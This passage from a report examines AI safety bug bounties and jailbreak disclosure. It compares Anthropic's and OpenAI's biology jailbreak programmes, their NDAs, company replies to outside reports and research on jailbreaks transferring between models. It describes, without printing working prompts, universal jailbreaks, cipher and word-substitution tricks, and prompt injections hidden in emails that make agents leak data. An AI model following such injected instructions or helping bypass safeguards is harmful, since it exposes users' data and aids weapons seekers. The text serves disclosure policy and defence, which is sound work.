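Anthropic's current programme runs continuously on HackerOne and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, limits it to biological threats. People apply through a form, and Anthropic accepts them on a rolling basis. Participants receive a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of the model with the same classifiers that protect Anthropic's most advanced public model. Anthropic scores the model's answers with an unpublished internal rubric and pays more for those that are more detailed and accurate. Participants know which system they are attacking and have permission to attack it, which is not always true of people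 who test the ordinary product.

That page does not give the number of people who have joined, the number of jailbreaks Anthropic has accepted or the amount it has paid. Anthropic's announcements give results only for the first two rounds, from 2024 and February 2025. Both rounds tested classifiers guarding a model that several newer ones have since replaced.

"Universal" also has a narrower meaning in these bounties than in CNAS's definition, where one piece of added text opens up many kinds of request. All of Anthropic's current questions concern biology. A prompt that got Claude to answer them could earn $35,000 even if it worked on nothing else, but a prompt that made Claude write every kind of malicious software and praise terrorists would earn nothing. This is reasonable for a company that thinks biological weapons are the worst outcome, but it means that a finding of "no universal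 jailbreak" covers only the subject tested.

Anthropic reasons that a universal jailbreak, which works every time, is more dangerous than a trick that works once, because someone building a weapon has to get through many steps and would need detailed help with most of them. That is plausible for a beginner, but an expert with one specific question about a pathogen might need only one answer. Anthropic's description of its ASL-3 safeguards lists the bounty alongside slower, more powerful classifiers that search past conversations, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

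### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI still excluded jailbreaks from its main bounty in 2025, but that July it opened a separate, private bounty for jailbreaks of ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user. According to OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), entrants needed experience in security, chemical and biological risk, or attacking AI systems. They submitted a short application with a 150-word plan, and OpenAI also invited people from a list it had already vetted. OpenAI ran similar bounties for GPT‑5 in September (*GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025) and for GPT-5.5 the following April (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). In July 2026 it turned the series into a standing programme (OpenAI, 2026).

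| Announced | Product | Task for a single prompt | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten biology and chemistry questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Five biology questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | A preset biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

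The prompt had to work in a fresh conversation, so participants could not gradually weaken the model's refusals over a long exchange. From GPT-5 onwards, it also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation system.

In the first two rounds, OpenAI offered $10,000 to the first team that got answers to all ten questions using several different prompts. It dropped that prize for GPT-5.5, leaving smaller awards for partial success at its own discretion. The April round also covered only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The same weakness in GPT-5.5 was out of scope if someone found it through the ordinary ChatGPT website, which many more people use.

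In its first three rounds, OpenAI offered the $25,000 only for the first universal jailbreak, whereas Anthropic pays for each new one. OpenAI's rule controls costs, but once someone has won, other participants have much less reason to report a second method that the first fix does not block. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement offers the reward for "a universal jailbreak" without specifying whether only the first qualifies.

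OpenAI has not published results for any of these rounds on its programme pages, including the number of participants, the hours they spent, or whether anyone won the main prize. In its July 2026 announcement, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward without explaining why, and by late October it had added no results to the announcement. It might have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded, or because somebody had and it wanted more such reports, but outsiders cannot tell which.

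Other evidence suggests that universal jailbreaks are not rare. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. They do not name the two models, and their standard for "universal" may not match OpenAI's ten questions. But if jailbreaks are that common in some leading models, the public has good reason to ask what the private bounties have found.

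### What OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty pays for

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety Bug Bounty, hosted on Bugcrowd like its security bounty. The new programme covers problems that could cause real harm but are not security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. The same OpenAI teams sort reports to both bounties and can move reports between them.

Most of the scope concerns agents, meaning products that browse, read email or run code for the user. OpenAI pays for reports of prompt injections in which an attacker's text makes someone else's agent do something harmful or leak that person's data. It also pays for reports of agents performing forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's own website, or other actions that could plausibly cause material harm. Reports can involve the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software such as calendars or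 databases. The other two categories protect OpenAI itself. One covers answers that reveal proprietary information, including information about the model's reasoning, and the other covers ways to evade account bans and controls on automated use.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a maximum reward of $7,500. To qualify, a researcher must report a severe problem that occurs consistently and suggest clear steps to fix it. Even then, OpenAI decides the amount.

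General jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI's examples are prompts that make the model rude or make it repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that compares the companies' schemes, reports that the rules also describe content problems as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". OpenAI gave almost the same reason in 2023. It will consider other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have a discrete remedy, and it directs people with dangerous biology jailbreaks to its private campaigns.

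That leaves a gap for jailbreaks that are dangerous in other fields. A jailbreak that produces working instructions for a chemical weapon is neither a rude answer nor a prompt injection, and OpenAI's later private rounds cover only biology. The case-by-case clause would cover it if OpenAI considered the fix discrete, but OpenAI says fixes for such problems usually are not. The forum post argues that every developer should at least pay for jailbreaks that give substantial help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.

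### The 50% rule

OpenAI rewards a prompt injection only if it is reproducible at least 50% of the time. This rule excludes, for example, an instruction hidden in an email that makes the victim's agent forward private messages one time in 100. An attacker who sends that email to 100 people has a 63% chance of hijacking at least one agent (1 − 0.99^100), and one who sends it to 10,000 people can expect to hijack about 100. A low success rate therefore protects each user fairly well but does little to stop the attacker, because email costs almost nothing to send.

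The rule is also hard to apply near its threshold, because a researcher sees only a sample of the model's behaviour. A flaw with a true success rate of exactly 50% qualifies, but a researcher who tries it ten times will see five or more successes only about 62% of the time. A flaw with a true rate of 40% should not qualify, but it will pass the same ten-trial test about 37% of the time. More trials reduce these errors for flaws above or below the threshold. With 100 attempts, the 40% flaw passes only about 3% of the time, and a 60% flaw passes about 98% of the time. OpenAI's announcement does not say how many attempts it expects.

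A practical argument for the threshold is that engineers have to check whether their fix worked. If an attack used to succeed half the time, it would fail five times in a row after an ineffective fix only about 3% of the time. For an attack that succeeds once in 100 tries, engineers would need about 300 failed attempts in a row to be similarly confident. They would have to do this for each report, and again whenever the model changed. That is a real burden, but a company can automate 300 attempts, and OpenAI has more computing power than the people reporting to it.

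The Bugcrowd rules, as quoted in the forum post, are looser than the announcement. They allow "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", as long as the researcher shows that the result was not a fluke. This is close to the standard of the OLMo panel, which required a credible pattern but no fixed rate. Reviewers could easily reach different decisions on the same report depending on which text they followed, and a researcher who read only the announcement might never submit a flaw with a 10% success rate.

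The forum post argues that the 50% threshold is far too high because a terrorist group needs only one successful jailbreak to make progress on a weapon. But OpenAI attached the threshold to prompt injection and data theft, and the public programme excludes weapons jailbreaks whatever their success rate. The objection is stronger for the email example, where one success does less harm but the attacker can try the attack on thousands of people.

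### AI-generated reports and the cost of triage

Any public bounty also has to deal with worthless reports. According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, the project behind curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving a growing number of unreliable reports, many of them AI-generated. Hale (2026) reported on 24 July, in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, that GitHub, the largest host of software code, had kept its bounty but split it into a public scheme and a private one.

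Both of these are software bounties, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how many machine-written reports its safety bounty receives. The problem is probably worse for model behaviour, though, because a report may take dozens of attempts to reproduce, and then someone with the right expertise has to decide whether the answer is dangerous. AI-generated reports can contain convincing but wrong chemical syntheses, and chemists who can tell these from working ones are expensive.

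This helps explain why the jailbreak bounties are private. Anthropic said in 2025 that it kept its programme invitation-only so that it could respond quickly to each submission. However, private entry favours people who already have a record and keeps out newcomers with good ideas. The forum post suggests a trial environment where applicants could show their methods without access to anything sensitive, with language models grading the attempts.

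Anthropic's February 2025 demo offers some evidence on machine grading. Claude graded each answer by judging how many details it shared with one from an internal model that had no safeguards. It refused to assess about 1% of submissions, and about 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic later calculated that corrections would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions. This grading worked much better than the automated scoring in the OLMo trial, which confused participants. But Anthropic had eight known questions and a reference answer for each. A public programme receives reports on any subject, with no reference answer, so the grader would have to assess their accuracy itself, as a chemist would for a chemistry report.

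### What OpenAI has paid out

According to the forum post, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded six vulnerabilities in total, and the average payout over the previous three months was $250, which the post gives as the minimum reward. The post dates from when the GPT-5.5 bounty was open, at most a few months after the Safety Bug Bounty's public launch. Within days of that launch, the same Bugcrowd listing showed two rewards averaging $500, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*.

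The two counts are consistent, since the total rose from two to six and the average fell. OpenAI announced the programme on 25 March 2026, so the post's start date of July 2025 does not fit. The author may have conflated the programme with the first private biology bounty, which opened in July 2025. The date affects the criticism, because six rewards would look like neglect over nearly a year but are a slow start over a few months. Even if all six had earned the full $7,500, the total would be $45,000, less than Anthropic paid for one week of its demo.

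Quinn found 417 rewards since 2023 in the listing for OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty, with a recent average of $590.95. A well-known programme should have produced more rewards in three years than a new one in a few months, but the low average shows that small payments are also normal for OpenAI's security reports. The forum author thinks the most likely reason for the small number of safety rewards is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but adds that too few people may have known about the safety programme, or that OpenAI may have been minimising what it paid for. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and rejects, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

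In early November 2026 OpenAI announced a large increase in its rewards for security vulnerabilities, with payments of up to $172,000. The increase does not extend to model behaviour. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the new sums as rewards for vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software, and Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* identifies the programme as the Security Bug Bounty. Neither article reports any change to the Safety Bug Bounty or the $50,000 biology reward, and nor does Clubic.

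OpenAI kept its base reward for an exceptional security finding at $100,000. It multiplies this by 1.30 if the flaw is in a recently launched feature and by 1.15 for a high-quality report. With both bonuses and the top level of a new loyalty scheme, the total reaches $171,925. Ordinary payments change more. In OpenAI's example, the reward for an attack that takes over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577.

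After the increase, the maximum security reward is about 23 times the maximum in the public safety programme. A prompt injection that leaks a user's conversations could plausibly go to either programme, and OpenAI can move reports between them, so its choice of programme could affect the payment more than the severity of the flaw does. Researchers who can find both kinds of flaw now have a financial reason to concentrate on security.

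### The dispute over confidentiality

Participants in the private bounties sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic lets them say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need its permission to disclose "Any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program", the test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models or the names of other participants. Under OpenAI's terms for the biology rounds up to April 2026, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". The July 2026 programme also requires an NDA.

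Neither company's public description gives an end date for the secrecy requirement or an exception for telling another developer or a government, though the signed contracts may. Anthropic's terms also let the company use, share and publish anything participants submit, indefinitely, so it can publish a jailbreak that its finder must keep secret.

Secrecy is most justified before a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who dislike the current NDAs, agree that publishing a working jailbreak too early could cause serious harm. The question sheets also need protection, because they list what Anthropic's biology experts most fear a model might explain, and a leaked list would be useless for the next round. Anthropic has some reason to keep resolved jailbreaks secret too, because a jailbreak can't be fully patched. If the company blocks one cipher, people who read a description of the attack can still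 try another.

These arguments justify hiding prompts and answers, but they are weaker as a reason to hide everything. In February 2025, within days of the demo ending, Anthropic published the number of successful participants, their names and a general description of their four most successful methods. It also described a chemical word-substitution trick. The classifiers in the demo were experimental, so Anthropic had less to lose than with a live product, but the example shows that a developer can report results without publishing instructions for an attack.

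Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the present terms protect the companies' reputations more than the public. Companies like to say that their models have withstood outside testing, but they grade the submissions themselves, using rubrics that participants cannot see. If the company rejects a jailbreak, the participant cannot appeal and, because of the NDA, cannot show the evidence to anyone else. A participant whose jailbreak also works on a rival's model may not be free to warn the rival. The public does not learn how often the safeguards fail.

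Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that NDAs are undoing the norm of a limited embargo, which took security researchers years to establish. They quote Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why a finder would give up the right to speak just to report someone else's faults, perhaps for no pay. Software companies have also started to put NDAs in their bounties, so AI companies did not invent the practice, but they adopted it in a field where researchers had no older public route to fall back on.

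Anthropic's reasons for disclosing software bugs sooner seem to apply in part to jailbreaks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reported in November 2026 that when Claude finds a serious vulnerability in another company's software, Anthropic will give that company 30 days before publishing, down from 90. The new deadline applies from January 2027 and does not cover reports that outsiders make to Anthropic. Anthropic argues that fixes no longer have to be made at human speed and that someone else's model is increasingly likely to find the same bug. Independent discovery makes secrecy less useful, and it seems at least as likely for jailbreaks if simple public techniques can produce dozens of them. The argument about faster fixes applies less well, because a developer can rarely call a jailbreak fixed. That might justify a longer embargo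 for jailbreaks, but it is hard to see why it would justify a permanent one.

Anthropic has different terms for cyber jailbreaks, which are covered by a separate, unpaid programme. It requires no NDA and lets finders publish once they and the company have agreed on timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same rules for biology jailbreaks, except that NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful answers.

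Nobody knows how many capable people the NDAs drive away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite comments about the GPT-5.5 bounty on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where one user said the work was very much within their interests but that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". A few comments are weak evidence. The February 2025 demo is slightly better evidence, because it was open to anyone and participants found a universal jailbreak in a week, whereas a selected group had found none in two months. But the demo also offered instant grading and tested a different version of the defence, so openness may not have been the reason for the difference.

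Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic has argued that some finders will sell jailbreaks on the black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid channels. Anthropic's bounty gives those people an alternative if it accepts their application and their jailbreak concerns biology. Finders who are turned away or refuse to sign can post the jailbreak publicly, as many already do on X, or try to reach the developer some other way.

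## What happens to researchers who report outside a bounty, 2025 to 2026

A researcher who finds a jailbreak but isn't in a private bounty must use whatever other channel the developer offers, and often there isn't one. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting rules of 264 AI companies. Of these, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting security problems of any kind, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws or AI products in their rules.

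### What 264 companies' policies cover

Piao and colleagues built their sample from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm whose customers use the lists to choose products. The sample includes model developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek as well as makers of apps and data-science tools, but not companies that only put a chatbot on their website. For each company, they checked for a security.txt file, a standard file listing a website's contact for security reports. They also looked on three bounty platforms, searched the web and read the company's own site.

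About 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty, and 16% had a disclosure programme that did not pay. Another 21 companies gave only a contact address. Model developers did much better than the rest. Only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data-science platforms.

Piao and colleagues then divided the AI-related text in the 48 policies into 422 passages and sorted these by theme. To test the method, two of the researchers sorted 100 passages independently. Their agreement scored 0.816 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

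Three of the 11 companies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them. The share was higher for prompt injection (10 of 14) and for model extraction, the theft of a model's workings by querying it (9 of 10). It was lower for hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up (1 of 7). Companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that threatened their own property or their customers' data.

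The jailbreak result comes from very few companies, so the acceptance rate would move by nine percentage points if one company changed its policy. The other companies may also accept AI flaws under general terms. Cursor's policy does not mention AI flaws, but the company has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

The companies gave several reasons for excluding jailbreaks and other AI flaws. Eight said reports showed no demonstrable impact, and seven said the behaviour was what they expected from a model. Five, including Meta, said the results could not be reproduced reliably, and four considered the risk low. Two, including OpenAI, said they could not fix such problems directly.

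Eight companies, including OpenAI, Cohere and GitHub, did not treat AI flaws as security vulnerabilities but offered another, unpaid way to report them, such as a form or an email address.

Researchers who report outside a bounty may have less legal protection. Safe harbor clauses appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not, or about one company in five overall. Even these clauses may not help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that a safe harbor for security research may not cover a flaw that the security program excludes.

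Piao and colleagues published the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, but their policy data stop in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its public Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic opened its programme for cyber jailbreaks. They also could not see the rules of private bounties. The study measures what companies promise to accept, so it cannot show whether anyone reads the reports.

### The Future of Life Institute's comparisons

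In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compared seven developers' bounties for model flaws and found that only Anthropic offered money for universal jailbreaks. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covered nine companies, and by then OpenAI was offering money for them too.

| Developer | Bounty for model flaws, 2025 | Bounty for model flaws, June 2026 | Risk Assessment grade, 2026 |
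|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks, up to $25,000 | Universal biology jailbreaks, up to $35,000 | C+ |
| OpenAI | None, but unpaid early access for testers | Universal biology jailbreaks, up to $25,000 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Some flaws, excluding jailbreaks | AI security and abuse flaws, up to $20,000 | C+ |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws only | Privacy and security flaws only, up to $30,000 | D+ |
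| xAI | None | Model behaviour excluded from security bounty | D- |
| DeepSeek | None | None found | F |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | None | None found | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not included | None found | F |
| Mistral | Not included | None found | F |

A panel of seven researchers and governance experts assigned the grades. FLI gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and from a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Reviewers gave each company a letter grade for a whole area of practice, using fixed definitions of each letter, and FLI averaged the results. Not every reviewer graded every area.

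Bug bounties are one of six indicators in the Risk Assessment area, which also includes tests for dangerous capabilities. FLI set no weights for the indicators and keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the bounties counted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote these grades while discussing how companies handle outside reports, but a C+ does not specifically measure how a company handles them.

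The index also contains some errors. FLI describes the GPT-5.5 biology bounty in its evidence on OpenAI but omits the public Safety Bug Bounty, which opened ten weeks before the cut-off. In the summary, FLI says Meta's bounties "cover catastrophic risk factors", but the detailed evidence describes a programme restricted to privacy and security. The descriptions of individual programmes are useful but worth checking against the companies' own rules.

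### Reports and the replies they drew

xAI excludes problems with the model itself from its bounty and tells researchers to email its safety team instead. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed the team about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. According to his essay with Gleave, he received only an automated response.

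*Beware of Agentic Botnets*, a 2026 paper on attacks that exploit models' tendency to invent names for online resources, reproduces companies' replies to the researchers' reports. On 7 May 2026, xAI thanked the researchers for their thorough work and told them that the problem lay in the model, not in xAI's infrastructure or applications. The researchers then wrote to the safety team, which replied on 19 May that it would be in touch if it needed more information.

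*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) records that Anthropic also answered on 7 May and closed the report, explaining that its security programme excluded hallucinations and that the applications belonged to other companies. It suggested a separate address for research on model behaviour. The researchers wrote there and had received no reply when they wrote the paper. Both companies had clearly read the original report and gave reasons for turning it down, but the researchers ran into difficulty when they followed the companies' directions to the teams that were supposed to handle such reports.

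According to *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), Anthropic gave an academic team no meaningful feedback on reports sent in April and May 2026, and Google did not answer two reports made through Gemini on 20 May, but OpenAI replied within days and passed the findings to the staff responsible.

Two other researchers, Fire and Rokach, told several leading developers about a universal jailbreak and called the response "underwhelming". Futurism reported that some companies did not reply, while others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bounties. The second answer matches what Piao and colleagues found in the written policies.

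DeepSeek gave a fuller explanation after CERT/CC, acting as coordinator, notified it of a jailbreak on 6 March 2025. In a statement dated 27 March and published in a CERT/CC advisory (Cullen, 2025), DeepSeek argued that the model had invented the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" it appeared to reveal, so no real information had leaked. It considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC's entry lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected".

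That label is confusing, since DeepSeek agreed that someone had bypassed its restrictions. But the reporter received an answer within three weeks, and other people can read and dispute it. This is one advantage of going through a coordinator, even when the developer rejects the report.

### Google's case against a jailbreak programme

Google has explained in more detail than most developers why its AI bug bounty excludes jailbreaks. Its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, from late 2024, gives three reasons. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. The programme pays whoever reports a bug first, and it is hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same bug. Any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so fully preventing them may be "completely infeasible".

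Google acknowledged in the same post that jailbreaks do real harm and that researchers kept asking for them to be included. It planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and identify duplicates.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute a later version of Google's argument, which holds that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They say some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. If so, the number of possible prompts matters less than the number of underlying techniques, and one good report could help against many prompts. Anthropic's bounty pays for each new universal jailbreak, which suggests that duplicates are manageable too, at least within one subject.

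Google's reasons are better arguments against paying for each jailbreak than against providing a way to report one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternative, the feedback system inside its products, and found two options. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but receives no acknowledgement. A user can also report unlawful content through a legal form, which carries the warning that a report "does not guarantee that any action will be taken".

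Both options are designed for complaints about a particular answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no way to describe the method that produced the answer, which an engineer would need to block the next attempt. Google asks researchers to give it reasonable notice before publishing any flaw, and says of its bounty that "we buy bugs, not silence". But someone who has only clicked a thumbs-down button has no contact to agree on a publication date with.

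### Why reports go unanswered

The best-documented explanation for how companies treat these reports is that OpenAI and Google have both said they doubt developers can fix jailbreaks one at a time. Google adds that reports are hard to verify. Its staff may follow a report exactly and fail to reproduce the behaviour, without knowing whether they made a mistake, the reporter did, or the model misbehaves only once in a hundred attempts. This explains why a company would refuse to pay or take a long time to investigate, but not why it would fail to acknowledge a report about chemical weapons.

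Stretched or missing teams could explain that, but the evidence is indirect. FLI found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which fits Barton-Cooper's experience. However, FLI relied largely on public documents, and xAI did not answer its survey. Large numbers of machine-written reports have overwhelmed some software bounties, but Google received just over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year of its programme. An inbox open to every kind of complaint probably receives far more, though that is a guess.

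Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may give companies a motive to leave jailbreak reports unacknowledged. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the records could help prove negligence in court. As evidence that liability worries developers, they point to OpenAI's support in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI. OpenAI retreated from that position after public criticism.

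The bill is evidence that OpenAI cares about liability, as most large companies do. It does not connect that concern to any unanswered report, and OpenAI is the company that replied to the academic team within days. Ignoring an email is also a poor way to avoid a record, because the sender keeps a copy, and a jury might think worse of a company that ignored a warning. Fear of liability could still affect what staff write down about a report internally. Only documents or testimony from inside a company could show whether it does, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer neither.

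Some reports probably go to the wrong place, an explanation with more evidence behind it than fear of lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues say that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem, and found that many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels. In spring 2026, two groups of researchers contacted Anthropic about model behaviour through different addresses, and neither received a useful answer from the address meant for such reports. Even Gleave, who knows staff at several developers, says that he and Barton-Cooper have needed personal contacts to get attention for their findings.

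### How much the cases can show

These accounts come mostly from people whose reports went badly, and they have more reason to write about it. Suppose a developer answers nine in ten reports and 50 researchers each send one. The chance that at least one gets no answer is over 99% (1 − 0.9^50), and that researcher is the most likely to complain in public. Participants in the private bounties may have had prompt and helpful replies that they can't describe because of their NDAs.

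Academic papers could correct this bias, because researchers often state whom they notified whether or not the outcome was interesting, but many papers give little more than that. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026), for example, gives 21 January 2026 as the date of its reports to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, and describes the process as still under way at submission. The ethics statement in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists five recipients, including Meta, but not their replies. If papers routinely gave the date and substance of each reply, somebody could calculate response rates for each developer.

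Barton-Cooper and Gleave also have an interest. They want an independent body to receive and grade reports, and Gleave's organisation does the kind of testing that such a body would need. This is a reason for caution about their account of the companies' motives, though not for doubting that xAI sent an automated response.

A single case can still reveal a serious fault in a reporting channel. Barton-Cooper used the address specified in xAI's rules, and he reported a problem that any triage system should give top priority. If no human replied, the system failed on a report where failure could do serious harm, however well it handles others.

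There is little evidence about fixes, and most of it concerns flaws other than jailbreaks. About one in six of the generative AI reports Google received led its product teams to make a change, roughly the same rate as in its wider bounty. Gleave says developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act.

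xAI may have acted on Barton-Cooper's report even though it did not answer him. He later found its model, Grok, much more resistant to his jailbreak than in autumn 2025. xAI has not confirmed whether it acted on the report, and it may have improved its safeguards for other reasons.

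## Telling every developer when a jailbreak works on several models

Some jailbreaks work on models from more than one company. In April 2025, CERT/CC published a notice about two jailbreaks that each got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other chatbots with almost the same wording.

A developer can learn about a jailbreak that works on several models from the finder, a coordinator such as CERT/CC, another developer, or a company that buys the finding and passes it on. Each route has different weaknesses, and only the coordinator has left a public record of whom it told and when.

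### Why jailbreaks carry over

Different developers train their language models on much of the same public web text, and their examples of requests to refuse tend to look alike, so their models plausibly misjudge some of the same inputs.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times each on 20 models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. They also measured how similar two models' internal representations are by checking whether both place the same harmless requests close together. In every pair with very similar representations, jailbreaks that were strong on one model tended to work on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared jailbreaks, so a finder can't rule out transfer just because two models seem unrelated.

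Shared training data explains less of why a jailbreak works on several models than one might expect. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 small models trained on 25 mixtures of text. They trained three models on each mixture, changing only the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values and the order in which it sees the text. They then made two versions of each model by giving it the same safety training with the examples in a different order. Two versions from the same run broke on nearly the same jailbreak prompts, with a correlation of 0.984, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation fell to 0.811 for separate runs on the same text, and only slightly further, to 0.779, for runs on different text.

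Strong jailbreaks still transferred well between models. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that broke a model most often and tried them on models trained on other text, where they worked about 92% as often. The ranking of attacks changed more. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on a second model trained on the same data in only 27% of pairs.

These models are tiny by commercial standards. They also share one design and one course of safety training, and no safety classifiers protect them, so a jailbreak that works on one company's product probably works on another's less often than these results imply. FAR.AI's tests of commercial models also suggest this. Its *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6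 Sol. FAR.AI made 1,500 attacks on each model and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology. Grok and Gemini are probably the two models that Barton-Cooper and Gleave left unnamed in their essay. The figures are totals for each model, so they don't show how many attacks worked on both.

A finder therefore has to test each model to know which developers to warn. It also matters that every affected developer gets the warning, because a person refused by one chatbot can take the same request to another.

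### The finder writes to each company

Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving reports of AI flaws don't pass them on by default, so the finder has to tell every affected developer unless somebody else does. Researchers had asked the group several times where to report a flaw that affected more than one developer. The answer was often several places, each with its own form and expectations.

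Developers' reporting forms are short. When Longpre and colleagues compared them, Anthropic's had five required fields, Google's eight or nine, and OpenAI's security form four. Gathering the evidence takes much longer, because each developer will want to see the pattern on its own model. A finder who puts ten harmful questions to each of eight chatbots, 20 times each, gets 1,600 answers that somebody has to read and sort by model version. If one company updates its model halfway through, the finder has to start again on that model. CNAS has proposed that a US government process do this cross-testing, and Longpre and colleagues have built a form, FLARE-AI, that can send one report to several recipients.

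Testing other companies' models also carries legal risk, because Anthropic's bounty gives permission to attack Claude but not to try the same prompt on Gemini.

The NDA is a further obstacle for people in the private bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally ambiguous whether someone who has submitted a jailbreak to one company may tell another that it works there too. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements both cover the jailbreaks that participants submit. On a plain reading, Anthropic's agreement still covers a submitted prompt that also works on Gemini. The finder could argue that they are telling Google a fact about Gemini, learned by testing Gemini, but a researcher without a lawyer would be unwise to rely on that argument.

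The finder can ask for consent, but neither company's public terms require it to agree or to answer by a given date. The first company has little to gain from agreeing. Its rival would learn about a weakness that the two models share, while the first company's own users would benefit only as much as everyone does when fewer chatbots explain how to grow a pathogen.

Bounties also make finders less likely to tell every developer. A finder whose biology jailbreak works on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could in principle collect a reward from each, but submitting the prompt to one company puts it under an agreement that may forbid submitting it to the other. Many finders would presumably choose the larger reward and leave the other company uninformed.

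Anthropic makes an exception in its unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks, which explicitly lets finders report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every bounty NDA to allow this, along with reports to governments. The usual worry about biology jailbreaks is that they will leak, and each extra recipient adds some risk. That risk seems small if the exception covers only the safety teams of other affected developers, who need to see the prompt to block it.

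Even with permission, the finder depends on each recipient to read the message. What happened to single reports in 2025 and 2026 is not encouraging for someone who has to write to eight companies.

### CERT/CC writes on the finder's behalf

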